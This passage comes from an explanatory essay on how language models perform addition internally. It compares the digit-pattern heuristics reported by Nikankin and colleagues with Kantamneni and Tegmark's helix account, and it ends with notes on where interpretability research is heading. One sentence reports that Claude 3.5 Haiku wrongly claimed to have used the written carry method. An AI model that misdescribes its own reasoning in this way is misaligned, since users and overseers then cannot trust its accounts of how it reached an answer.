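The input is 1 for sums that end in 5, 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. If the neuron fires only when its input exceeds 0.9, it fires for exactly the sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a digit-pattern neuron, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix. A wave with a period of 2 can similarly produce a neuron for even sums, and a wave with a period of 100 can help produce a range neuron.

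Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on periodic features, but argue that these features are only part of the mechanism. The main remaining disagreement is whether the model first computes a single representation of the sum, from which later neurons extract different properties, or whether the heuristics work largely independently. The helix for $a+b$ is good evidence for a shared representation in GPT-J, but weaker evidence for one in Llama 3, the model family Nikankin and colleagues focused on. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves think language models probably combine several algorithms.

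The 96% for the circuit and the 75% for the helix measure different things, so they don't settle whether language models add with one algorithm or many heuristics. The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but not that their heuristics fully describe what those components do. The 75% comes from directly testing a description of the neurons. A comparable test of the heuristics would replace each neuron with its rule, as Singh and colleagues did for Othello-GPT.

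Periodic features also make the rules for addition more systematic than the rules found for Othello's board. Shifting the wave by one number turns the rule for sums ending in 5 into the rule for sums ending in 6. A short description can therefore specify a whole family of rules, which brings them closer to a single algorithm. But GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, so a single helix does not cover both two-digit and three-digit numbers. These models seem to have learned some of the general structure of addition, but not a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

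### Single-pass arithmetic and written reasoning

In all these experiments, the model answers in a single pass and each number is one token. A model that splits numbers into digits may need other methods. A model that writes out its steps can use the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly claimed to have used, adding one pair of digits at a time and reading the carry from what it has already written. Each step then needs only a small sum, which simple rules can handle reliably.

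Current models rely on long written reasoning for hard mathematics, often with tools such as programs that calculate exactly or check proofs. The heuristics they use for short sums therefore reveal little about which theorems they can prove. But the computation models do without writing it out still matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

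No one has completed this kind of analysis for a whole frontier model. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it has shifted towards research that can help with safety sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if that is right, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In GPT-J, they can describe many of the neurons that add two numbers, but they haven't found the step that turns two helices into one.
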